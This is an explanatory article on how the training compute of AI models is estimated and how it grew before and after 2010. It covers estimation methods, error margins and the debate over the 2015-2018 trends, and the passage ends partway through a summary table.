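# Training compute before and after deep learning, and its use in AI governance

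## What is training compute, and how is it estimated?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. People usually explain progress in AI by three inputs (algorithms, data and compute), and compute is the easiest to count. The training compute of well-known models doubled roughly every two years until about 2010, and has doubled about every six months since then. Lawmakers have begun to use training compute in regulation. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of models whose training compute exceeds a fixed amount.

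### Units and terms

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a chip or cluster of chips performs per second. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many papers write "FLOPS" or "FLOPs" for either. A chip that runs at 10^12 FLOP/s for 100 seconds performs 10^14 FLOP. Papers from the late 2010s often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work of a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

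Most of the figures in current use come from *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Chips can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database, counts that instruction as two FLOP, as manufacturers do when they rate their chips. Some measuring software counts it as one, so a comparison that overlooks the difference can be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for precision, so an operation on less precise 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

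A model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats these steps many times. The whole process is called a training run. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Inference also uses compute, but it is not counted as training compute.

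### Which runs count

Published figures for training compute nearly always count only a model's final training run. They leave out the small experiments, failed runs, comparisons of settings and unreleased models that are usually part of developing a large model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) records only final runs because papers often do not report the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* adds that anyone reproducing a model would need to repeat only the final run.

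A model's training compute is a poor guide to what the whole project consumed, because it omits the large amount of compute used outside the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs of released models at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

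Sources also differ slightly in what they count as training compute. In its figure for a model, Epoch AI includes the compute used to train any pretrained model the developer built on, but it records later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) in a separate column.

### Why researchers track it

*AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, made the subject widely known. It argued that compute can be counted, while algorithmic ideas and data quality are hard to track, and that in many fields more compute had led predictably to better results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) then measured this relationship for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with under a thousand to over a billion parameters and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell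 smoothly as compute grew, following a power law in which every tenfold increase in compute, if well divided between a larger model and more data, cut the loss by about 11%. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* argues that records of compute also help historians of the field separate gains due to scale from those due to new methods, and that reported figures would give regulators a concrete measure to use.

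### Two methods, and AlexNet worked through both

Developers usually do not publish the training compute of their models, so researchers estimate it using two methods that Amodei and Hernandez set out in 2018. The first, based on the hardware, multiplies the number of chips by their running time and their speed. The second, based on the model, multiplies the number of operations required per example by the number of examples the model processed.

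AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is a good test because its paper gives enough detail for both. The paper states that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 chips, which were graphics cards for video games. Each has a theoretical peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. No training run reaches the peak. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and some parts of the work do not divide evenly among the processor's cores. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation, and OpenAI assumed 33%. The hardware method then gives:

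2 chips × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 4.96 × 10^17 FLOP

For the counting method, one image requires about 0.75 billion multiply-add steps on its way through the network, and each step is two FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because for every layer the computer calculates two things, the correction to the layer's own parameters and the error to hand back to the layer before it, and each takes about as many operations as the forward pass did. Forward and backward together therefore cost three times the forward pass alone. AlexNet went through its 1.2 million images 90 times:

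1.2 × 10^6 images × 90 × 0.75 × 10^9 multiply-adds × 2 × 3 = 4.86 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI gives this product as 4.7 × 10^17, which is slightly low. The two results differ by about 2%, which is less than the uncertainty in the inputs. The training time of "between five and six days" alone leaves a margin of 9% either way, and the utilisation is an educated guess. OpenAI's appendix applies both methods to four other models, and the largest gap there is a factor of 1.4.

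When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers counting operations, because utilisation is hard for outsiders to know. Its guide gives a typical utilisation of 30 to 50% for large runs spread over many chips.

### The rule for language models

For transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, the counting method shrinks to a rule that fits on one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

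A token is a word or a piece of a word. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Kaplan and colleagues derived the rule this way and stated that it leaves out the operations a transformer uses to compare the tokens in a passage with one another. The number of these operations grows with the length of the passage, but it stays relatively small as long as the model is wide compared with the length of text it reads at once.

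The rule can be applied to OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Six times their product is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, some 640,000 times the figure for AlexNet. The paper gives the same total, but it uses the same rule, so the match does not independently confirm the estimate. It leaves out the compute used to compare tokens, on the ground that this is typically less than 10% of the total for such models.

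Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. For these models, the rule counts only the active parameters, and using the total overestimates compute, sometimes by a lot. Researchers still rely on the rule. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses it to compare that model with others and warns that the result is an estimate, not a measured total. The figure for its own model excludes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and the figures for the other models vary in which stages they include.

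### How large the errors are

OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of 2 to 3 for models from 2012 onwards, and checked most of these figures with the people who had built the models. For older systems it aimed only to be within a factor of ten, because early computers varied so much and early papers often left out the hardware.

Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2, because their two methods had differed by about that much when applied to the same few models (at most a factor of 1.7, according to the Epoch AI guide). To test how such errors could affect their trends, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between 1/2 and 2 and refitted the trend, repeating this a thousand times. This is a sensible test for random errors, but it would not catch an error common to many estimates. The assumed utilisation could be one such error. According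 to a note in Epoch AI's web summary of the same work, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), the team often assumed a utilisation of 10%. With OpenAI's figure of 33%, the compute estimate for the same chips and training time would be 3.3 times as high. A constant error would shift the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, but one that grew or shrank over the years would also distort the growth rate.

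Epoch AI now grades each entry in its database by how certain the estimate is. "Confident" means that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate with 90% probability, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Small omissions in what developers report can lower a model's grade. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported using one chip for one week of training but didn't report the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

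### Why closed models are harder

One method needs the number of parameters and tokens, and the other needs the number of chips and days of training. Only the developer has these facts, and developers of closed models, which the public can use but not download, often publish neither set. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked for compute estimates for 62 systems he had selected. He found none for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in his sample, but found estimates for all 35 models with downloadable parameters.

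Even open developers often report their compute poorly. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open releases against a published transparency standard, and only two fully met its requirement on the compute of the final run. But the developers of 37 releases disclosed how much data they had used, and anyone can count a model's parameters once they are downloadable. An outsider can then estimate the compute with the rule of six, even if the developer has not.

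Researchers have to estimate the training compute of closed models from indirect evidence. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a data centre in Arizona to help estimate the size of the cluster, which it put at between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and guessed that training took 90 to 165 days. The highest number of chip-days in those ranges is more than four times the lowest, even before accounting for uncertainty about utilisation. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o was 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its highest estimate for the video model Sora Turbo was 100 times its lowest. It grades even its figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023, as speculative, because the figure relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the duration of training.

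If the hardware is unknown as well, Epoch AI can estimate a closed model's compute from its scores on standard tests, using a curve fitted to the scores of models with known compute. This method overestimates the compute of a developer whose methods are better than its rivals'. Using these estimates to study how compute affects performance would also be circular, so Epoch AI advises removing them first. Some studies have little to rely on except estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) took its parameter and token counts for large proprietary models from the estimates of a single website, the only source its authors knew of.

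### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Researchers usually express the growth of training compute as a doubling time. If compute doubles every T months, it doubles 12/T times in a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) annually. Three doubling times recur in the literature. Sevilla and colleagues found 21.3 months for 1952 to 2010 and 5.7 months for most models from 2010 to 2022, while OpenAI had found 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Small differences in doubling time become enormous when they compound:

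| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years, if it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 21.3 months | about 1.5× | about 50× |
| 5.7 months | about 4.3× | about 2 million× |
| 3.4 months | about 11.5× | about 42 billion× |

Exponential growth in training compute is hard to read on an ordinary chart, because the values for the latest models are so large that all earlier ones lie flat along the bottom. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the value by ten. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, because a quantity that grows by the same factor every year rises by the same distance every year. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the growth rate has changed. The slope is often given in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, so a doubling time of 5.7 months corresponds to a slope of about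 0.63.

Estimation errors can be measured on the same scale. An error of a factor of 2 is one doubling, or about six months of growth at the pace since 2010, which hardly affects a trend over decades. An error of a factor of 31 is almost five doublings, or more than two years of growth, and can easily put a particular model on the wrong side of a legal limit.

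## How did training compute grow before deep learning, and when did that change?

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became the main approach in AI research in the early 2010s. The record of training compute begins six decades earlier with Theseus, a remote-controlled mouse that the mathematician Claude Shannon built in 1950. According to Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), Theseus could find its way out of a maze and remember the route. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 40 operations.

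| System | Date | What it learned | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | 1950 | the way through a maze | 40 |
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | to sort simple images | 6.9 × 10^5 |
| NetTalk | 1987 | to pronounce English text | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | to play backgammon | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | to recognise objects in photographs | 4.7 × 10^17 |

The dates and compute figures come from Epoch AI, and the early ones are rough. For old machines that worked with whole numbers, the database counts integer operations instead of floating-point ones, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

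Growth in training compute is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often use the term more loosely to mean that computer performance doubles at that pace. If researchers had kept training their systems on the same number of machines for the same length of time, training compute would have grown at about this rate because the machines got faster. It did grow at about this rate from the Perceptron to NetTalk, increasing about 40,000-fold in 30 years, or doubling every 24 months. But from NetTalk to TD-Gammon, it grew about 640-fold in five years, doubling about every six months. The growth rate depends heavily on which two systems you compare, so researchers fit a line through all of them.

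### The two growth rates

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate straight lines, on a logarithmic scale, to the training compute of systems published before 2010 and those published since. Compute doubled every 21.3 months (95% interval 16.2 to 31.3) across 19 systems from 1952 to 2009, and every 5.6 months (95% interval 5.0 to 6.2) across 98 systems from 2010 to 2022. The two-year doubling of Moore's law is within the early interval but far outside the later one.

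The paper gives the early doubling time as 21.3 months, but its abstract rounds this to 20 and its conclusion gives 18. Over 58 years, an 18-month doubling time produces about 60 times as much growth as one of 21.3 months. The figure to use is 21.3 months, because it fits the early trend line's rise from 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP.

Twelve years at each rate show how much the change mattered:

- at 21.3 months, 144 / 21.3 ≈ 6.8 doublings, or about 100 times as much compute;
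- at 5.6 months, 144 / 5.6 ≈ 25.7 doublings, or about 55 million times as much.

Lennart Heim also gives 55 million in his summary of the study by Sevilla and colleagues. The figure is imprecise, because the interval for the later doubling time allows values from about 10 million to about 470 million.

The web summary by Sevilla and colleagues gives a much larger figure for growth since 2010, a factor of 10 billion, along with a doubling time of five to six months. These can't both describe the trend line, because 10 billion is about 33 doublings, and 33 doublings in twelve years means one every 4.3 months. The summary doesn't identify the systems behind this figure, but it probably compares a small system from 2010 with one of the largest from 2021 or 2022. For example, Epoch AI's table lists a simple neural network from May 2010 at 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP and Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a language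 model that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October 2021, at 8.6 × 10^23, a factor of 2.5 billion. Such a comparison mixes growth over time with the gap between small and large projects in any one year, so a factor of 55 million describes the trend better.

### OpenAI's addendum and the "AI winters"

OpenAI had already looked at the earlier period in 2019, in an addendum to its 2018 analysis. Girish Sastry and colleagues added ten older papers, starting with the perceptron, which they dated to 1959. They found that compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and much faster after that. The later study by Sevilla and colleagues agrees, but the two are not fully independent because the later one took some of its systems from earlier datasets.

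In the addendum, Sastry and colleagues also saw little sign in the compute data of the booms and busts usually described in histories of AI, including the "AI winters", when funding for AI and interest in it collapsed.

Ten papers are too few to show a winter, however.

These older estimates average about one every five years over a 53-year span. Their factor-of-ten margin of error equals almost seven years of growth at a two-year doubling time. Training compute could therefore have stayed flat for five years without the pause being visible on the chart.

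### What a line through 19 systems can show

The early growth rate is also based on only 19 systems over nearly six decades, and systems of the same age differed enormously. In Epoch AI's table, a version of the Perceptron from March 1960 took 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP to train, while ADALINE, a small learning machine that Stanford University published three months later, took 6.6 × 10^3. The Perceptron used about 110,000 times as much compute, an increase that would take 30 years at the trend's doubling time of 21.3 months. The slope can therefore change a good deal depending on which systems are in the sample, especially near the two ends of the line.

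Sevilla and colleagues chose their systems partly by judgement. A system had to learn, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical significance or use in a notable setting. Models from 2020 onwards had had little time to collect citations, so the researchers chose these subjectively. They also excluded five systems with unusually low compute, which they picked out by eye before setting a statistical cut-off. Epoch AI's citation test now requires more than 5,000 citations, so its current database is not quite the same kind of sample.

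According to the paper, this biases the dataset towards academic papers over commercial systems, papers in English, and large, recent models. Obscure papers from recent decades are also easier to find than those from the 1960s, so a bigger sample would probably add more small experiments towards the end of the early period than at its start. The paper predicts that this would make the early doubling time slightly longer.

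Other additions would make it shorter. Epoch AI's table now includes two language models from June 2007, KN-LM and SB-LM, which took 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Both used more compute than AlexNet did five years later. The 2022 trend very likely excludes them, since Our World in Data, using the same dataset, described AlexNet as the largest system up to 2012. SB-LM used about 7,000 times as much compute as the early trend line gives for 2009.

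The larger table also makes the early growth look much less steady. Among the systems with an estimate, none exceeded the 1960 Perceptron until NetTalk in 1987, and NetTalk exceeded it only 39-fold. Moore's law would have given a factor of about 12,000 over those 27 years. The record then rose about 50-million-fold in the 20 years from NetTalk to SB-LM, doubling about every nine months, and did not rise again until January 2013. These records are not a better estimate of the trend, because Sevilla and colleagues warn that a few exceptional projects dominate lines fitted to record-setting systems, and about half of the table's pre-2010 systems have no compute estimate. But they suggest that the two-year doubling is an average over very uneven periods rather than a steady pace over 60 years.

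The evidence for the speed-up itself is stronger. The later growth rate is estimated from five times as many systems as the early one, and even the fastest early rate within the interval, a doubling every 16.2 months, is far slower than the slowest later rate. Sevilla and colleagues also found a speed-up among record-setting systems alone, from a doubling every 19.9 months before 2009 to one every 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016. This second result is weaker evidence because it uses ten systems before the break and seven after it, and because including the 2007 language models would change it.

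### 2010 or 2012?

Many accounts date the start of deep learning to September 2012, when AlexNet won ImageNet, a competition in recognising objects in photographs. AlexNet was large, it beat the traditional methods by a wide margin, and its developers trained it on graphics chips, or GPUs (graphics processing units). Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, because earlier systems already had some or all of these features:

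- **GPU training.** Researchers had described the use of GPUs for large models by 2005 and were training image-recognition networks on them by 2006. In 2009, a team trained a network with 100 million parameters this way.
- **Size and depth.** Models at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output), where AlexNet, by the paper's count, had eight.
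- **Results.** Cireşan's networks clearly improved on the best earlier results in recognising handwritten digits, and in 2010 a language model by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues beat all its competitors on a standard test based on the *Wall Street Journal*.

Speech recognition also turned to deep learning early. Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton held a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009, and by 2012 four leading research groups had published a joint paper supporting the approach. Sevilla and colleagues take this as evidence that opinion in the field shifted between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's victory.

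For the growth rates, the choice hardly matters. Moving the break from 2010 to 2012 shifts seven systems from the later group to the earlier one:

| Start of the deep learning era | Doubling time before (95% interval) | Doubling time after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months (16.2 to 31.3), 19 systems | 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2), 98 systems |
| 2012 | 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0), 26 systems | 5.7 months (4.9 to 6.7), 91 systems |

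Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump in compute at the transition, only a change in its growth rate. Both dates fit the data about equally well, so compute alone can't be used to choose between them. They base their case for 2010 on the history of the methods.

### Why growth sped up

Researchers have proposed three causes: GPUs, better ways of training on many chips at once, and a greater willingness to spend money. GPUs suit neural networks because training mostly repeats the same simple operations on many numbers, and a GPU can do many of these at once. According to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning before 2012. But switching to a faster kind of chip can explain only part of the growth, because it raises compute once. After that, compute grows only as fast as the new chips improve, unless researchers also use more of them or run them for longer.

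Researchers did use more chips. According to OpenAI, most of the large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. From 2014 to 2016, they used 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5 to 10 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The number of chips therefore grew roughly tenfold, while the speed of each chip grew about fivefold. OpenAI concluded that better hardware contributed to the growth in compute, but that the main causes were new ways to use chips in parallel and the willingness to pay for them.

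Heim also attributes the growth largely to spending. He points out that the performance of the world's fastest supercomputer grew only about 245-fold while training compute grew some 50-million-fold. Training compute could grow so much faster because it started from a low base. Several well-known systems of 2011 ran on one to four chips.

More recent work on the whole period since 2010 reaches similar conclusions. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to spending and a smaller part to better hardware, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) names larger AI supercomputers as the main source. These explanations largely overlap, since developers spend the money on more chips. The effects of spending and parallel training are harder to separate. A company has little reason to buy a thousand chips for one training run until its engineers can make them work together, and a laboratory that can't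 afford the chips has little use for methods of doing so.

Explaining what changed around 2010 requires knowing how many chips the earlier systems used and for how long. Epoch AI's table lists more than 120 systems from before 2010 but gives a chip count for only six. Four of these ran on a single processor. The other two, the language models of 2007, used 400 and 1,500 processors, so training on many processors was possible before deep learning, even if it was rare. In 2019, Sastry and colleagues thought that limits on usable compute and willingness to spend had probably both shaped the trend, but that it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion from the data alone.

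## Did the trend change again between 2015 and 2018?

Researchers largely agree that training compute began to grow faster around 2010, but they disagree about what happened later in that decade. In 2018, OpenAI found that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. In 2021, Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that it had almost stopped growing. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues proposed that the largest models had followed a separate trend from late 2015. Much of the disagreement comes from a few programs that play the board game Go.

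### OpenAI's 3.4 months

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez fitted one trend line to 15 systems. The first was AlexNet, and the last were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind published in late 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold over the period, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it about sevenfold.

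Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had published enough detail to estimate how much. They left important results that needed little compute out of the fit and listed them in an appendix. One of these is the transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days (7.7 × 10^18 FLOP) to train in June 2017. On OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero took roughly 20,000 times as much later that year. The 3.4-month doubling time therefore describes the most ambitious projects, and compute for typical projects may have grown at a different pace.

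OpenAI also had an explanation for the steep end of its line. Until 2016, dividing the training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns, so very large runs had limited value. New methods then made it possible to use many more chips:

- much larger batches, the groups of examples a model processes before each correction of its parameters;
- architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design;
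- expert iteration, in which a program searches for better moves than it would play by instinct and then trains on them.

Google's specialised AI chips and faster connections between chips also helped. For an architecture search that trained 12,800 networks, counting operations gives an estimate of 22 petaflop/s-days, and the hardware method gives 31. DeepSpeech2, a speech-recognition system from December 2015, used about 0.3 petaflop/s-days.

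Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. But the largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, and they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

### Lyzhov's stall

Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute of the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. According to the summary by Sevilla and colleagues, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the growth rate OpenAI reported, it would have used about 500 times as much.

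Lyzhov estimated that staying on OpenAI's trend line in 2021 would have required a training run with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. But if compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero onwards, the largest run by spring 2021 would have used more than 3,000 times the compute of GPT-3. The two multiples are consistent only if AlphaGo Zero was about 30 times above OpenAI's trend line. In that case, part of the apparent stall would be due to other projects catching up with AlphaGo Zero.

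The estimates were also disputed. Lyzhov estimated that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, took 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. In the comments on Lyzhov's post, a reader pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10^24, which would have kept the field roughly on trend. That calculation assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov replied that the 14 days probably covered the whole group, and instead used the 12 agents and 44 days in DeepMind's later paper. Another reader then objected that Lyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22, a fortieth of the highest estimate.

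If AlphaStar used no more compute than Lyzhov thought, the record for training compute did stall. It had grown 300,000-fold in about five years after AlexNet, then took more than two years to double again, with GPT-3. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, concluded that growth at the rate OpenAI had reported could not last long.

### A separate trend for the largest models

Sevilla and colleagues thought that OpenAI and Lyzhov had both mixed two groups of models. In their account, most models stayed on the trend that had begun around 2010, while in late 2015 large companies started a second trend far above it with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program.

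To separate the groups, they gave each model a Z-score:

Z = (log of the model's compute − average log compute of models from about the same time) / standard deviation of those logs

The standard deviation measures how widely the models are spread, so a model with a Z-score of 1 is one standard deviation above the average of its contemporaries. Models from 2016 onwards with a score above 0.76 counted as "large-scale". The researchers picked these models by eye before setting the cut-off, as they had with the low-compute systems they excluded.

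A cut-off like this will always produce a group of large models. In a single bell-shaped distribution, about 22% of models would score above 0.76. In the data for 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 models (24%) did. The size of the group is therefore not evidence that there are two kinds of model.

Over those years, training compute doubled every 10.7 months for the large models (95% interval 7.9 to 25.6) and every 5.9 months for the other 60 (4.4 to 7.9). The paper's headline table uses 16 large models and gives a doubling time of 9.9 months for them.

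The paper is inconsistent about how much more compute the large models needed than the others. The abstract gives 10 to 100 times as much, the main text 100 times, and the conclusion 100 to 1,000 times. These figures may differ because the gap between the fitted lines shrinks over time, from about 1,300-fold in 2016 (4 × 10^21 versus 3 × 10^18 FLOP) to 30-fold in 2022 (6 × 10^23 versus 2 × 10^22 FLOP). At those rates, the lines would meet and the separation would end in about 2027.

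Sevilla and colleagues called their choice of large models intuitive, wrote that the slower growth might be noise, and concluded that they were not confident in the distinction between large models and the rest. They listed 13 models that could reasonably go in either group, including the image generator DALL-E and the language model Megatron-LM. They also tried other cut-offs. Lowering the cut-off from 0.76 to 0.54 enlarged the large group from 20 models to 32 in a slightly bigger sample, but the doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The slow rate therefore doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, though every version of the test assumes that there are two groups.

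The researchers argued for a separate category mainly on the basis of cost. Rough outside estimates put AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and AlphaStar at $12 million, compared with an estimated $4.6 million for GPT-3. The researchers suggested that publicity might have justified spending so much on the two game-playing systems. Showcase projects like these don't form a regular series. When the researchers fitted a trend to game-playing systems alone, the interval for the growth rate was so wide that it included falling compute.

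The slower growth also nearly disappears among record-setting models if AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master are excluded. The record then doubled every 7.5 months after 2016, compared with every 7.2 months between 2009 and 2016. Including the two programs makes the later doubling time 8.5 months according to the paper's table, but a year according to its text.

### Recovering OpenAI's figure

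Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, much longer than OpenAI's estimate. To find out why, they refitted their data using only the 31 models between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaZero in December 2017. The doubling time fell to 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months that includes OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's estimate was about right for those five years, but training compute grew more slowly afterward.

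From AlphaZero to February 2022, training compute doubled every 4.5 months, so growth appears faster in each half of the period than over the whole. This is possible because the trend line for the first half ends at 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the second starts 20 times lower, at 5 × 10^19. Models did not suddenly shrink at the end of 2017, so the gap probably arises because the Go programs raise the end of the first line and the second sample begins with many smaller projects.

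Sevilla and colleagues thought these results could mean either that all models had followed one trend, which slowed after 2017, or that the large models had left the main trend in 2015. They preferred the second reading, partly because the training compute of ordinary models had grown at almost the same rate in both halves of the period (doubling every 4.5 and 4.2 months).

### The ten largest models

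Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 with 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It dropped the Z-score and defined a frontier model as one among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. This rule needs no judgement by eye and is less sensitive to outliers and to the number of small models in the database. Between 2010 and May 2024, the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year under the new definition, but that of large-scale models would have grown only 3.7-fold under the old one. Changing the number of models has much less effect, since any cutoff from the top five to the top twenty gives annual growth between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold.

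To test whether growth had changed, Epoch AI fitted four shapes to the data on a logarithmic scale: a straight line, a line with a bend, a line with a bend that could also jump to a new level, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. More flexible shapes nearly always fit past data better, so it compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters. A difference of more than five usually counts as strong evidence for the shape with the lower score.

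The bent line fit the data better than the straight one by 38 points, or by 21 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. It also fit better in all 1,000 random resamples of the data. The bend is a slowdown around the start of 2018, though without the two Go programs the interval for its date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. After the bend, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year without the two programs, or 3.3-fold with them.

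Epoch AI prefers to leave out the Go programs because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which is unusual among modern models. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. The 3.3-fold figure also depends on fitting a bent line with no jump. With the Go programs included, a line with a jump scores six points better than the bent line and gives growth of 4.4-fold a year after the jump.

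A second test barely shows the slowdown that was clear in the first. Epoch AI repeatedly set aside a tenth of the models, fitted each shape to the rest and measured how well it predicted the ones left out. With the Go programs excluded, the bend lowered the average squared error from 0.53 to 0.51, and adding a jump as well raised it to 0.54.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had also found a slowdown. He kept only models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder, and a bent line fit the data better than a straight one by 32 BIC points. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the top-ten rule, but Lohn used Epoch AI's data, so it is not independent confirmation.

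Epoch AI found no such change across notable models as a whole. None of the more complicated trends fit the data reliably better than a constant 4.1-fold annual growth rate. Compute for the largest models grew 6.9-fold a year until June 2020, then slowed back to roughly the same pace as the rest.

One possible explanation is a "compute overhang", meaning that much more compute was available than researchers were using. Early deep learning experiments were small, so once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly by moving to bigger GPU clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this account and doesn't have enough information to identify the cause.

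Sevilla and colleagues had suggested a similar obstacle, the difficulty of dividing a massive model among many chips. Their other possible explanations were limited budgets, large models that companies kept secret, and the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. The shortage may have worsened the slowdown, but it came too late to explain why the slowdown began around 2018.

### Language models catch up

The kind of model at the frontier also changed in these years. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models to use more than 10^23 FLOP, and they used over ten times as much as any earlier model, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*. Language models reached that level about two years later. They then became the main type of large model, and after 2021 no game-playing system in the dataset used that much compute.

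Training compute for language models grew faster than for the field as a whole because it had started from a much lower level. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, when the transformer appeared, to May 2024. It began its analysis in 2017 because it had only 21 estimates for earlier language models.

Training compute for the ten largest language models began growing more slowly around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, when language models had caught up with game-playing systems. From then until May 2024, it grew about 5-fold a year. That estimate has a wide interval, 3.1 to 7.3, and a version of the fit that allows a jump gives 6.7. Even so, 9.5-fold a year is a poor guide to future growth, because much of it came from that catching up.

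This also helps explain Lyzhov's stall. DeepMind had raised the record with programs that few others tried to match in size, and language models did not pass it until 2020. The stall in those years reflects a shift in the lead from one field to another more than a general loss of interest in larger models.

### Which estimate fits later models?

The table gives the main estimates. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals for Sevilla and colleagues and mostly 90% intervals for Epoch AI.

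| Source | Period | Models counted | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 15 prominent systems | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | 2018 to 2020 | largest models | under 1.4× | over 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Sept. 2012 to Dec. 2017 | all 31 | 9.5× (3.8 to 19.5) | 3.7 months |
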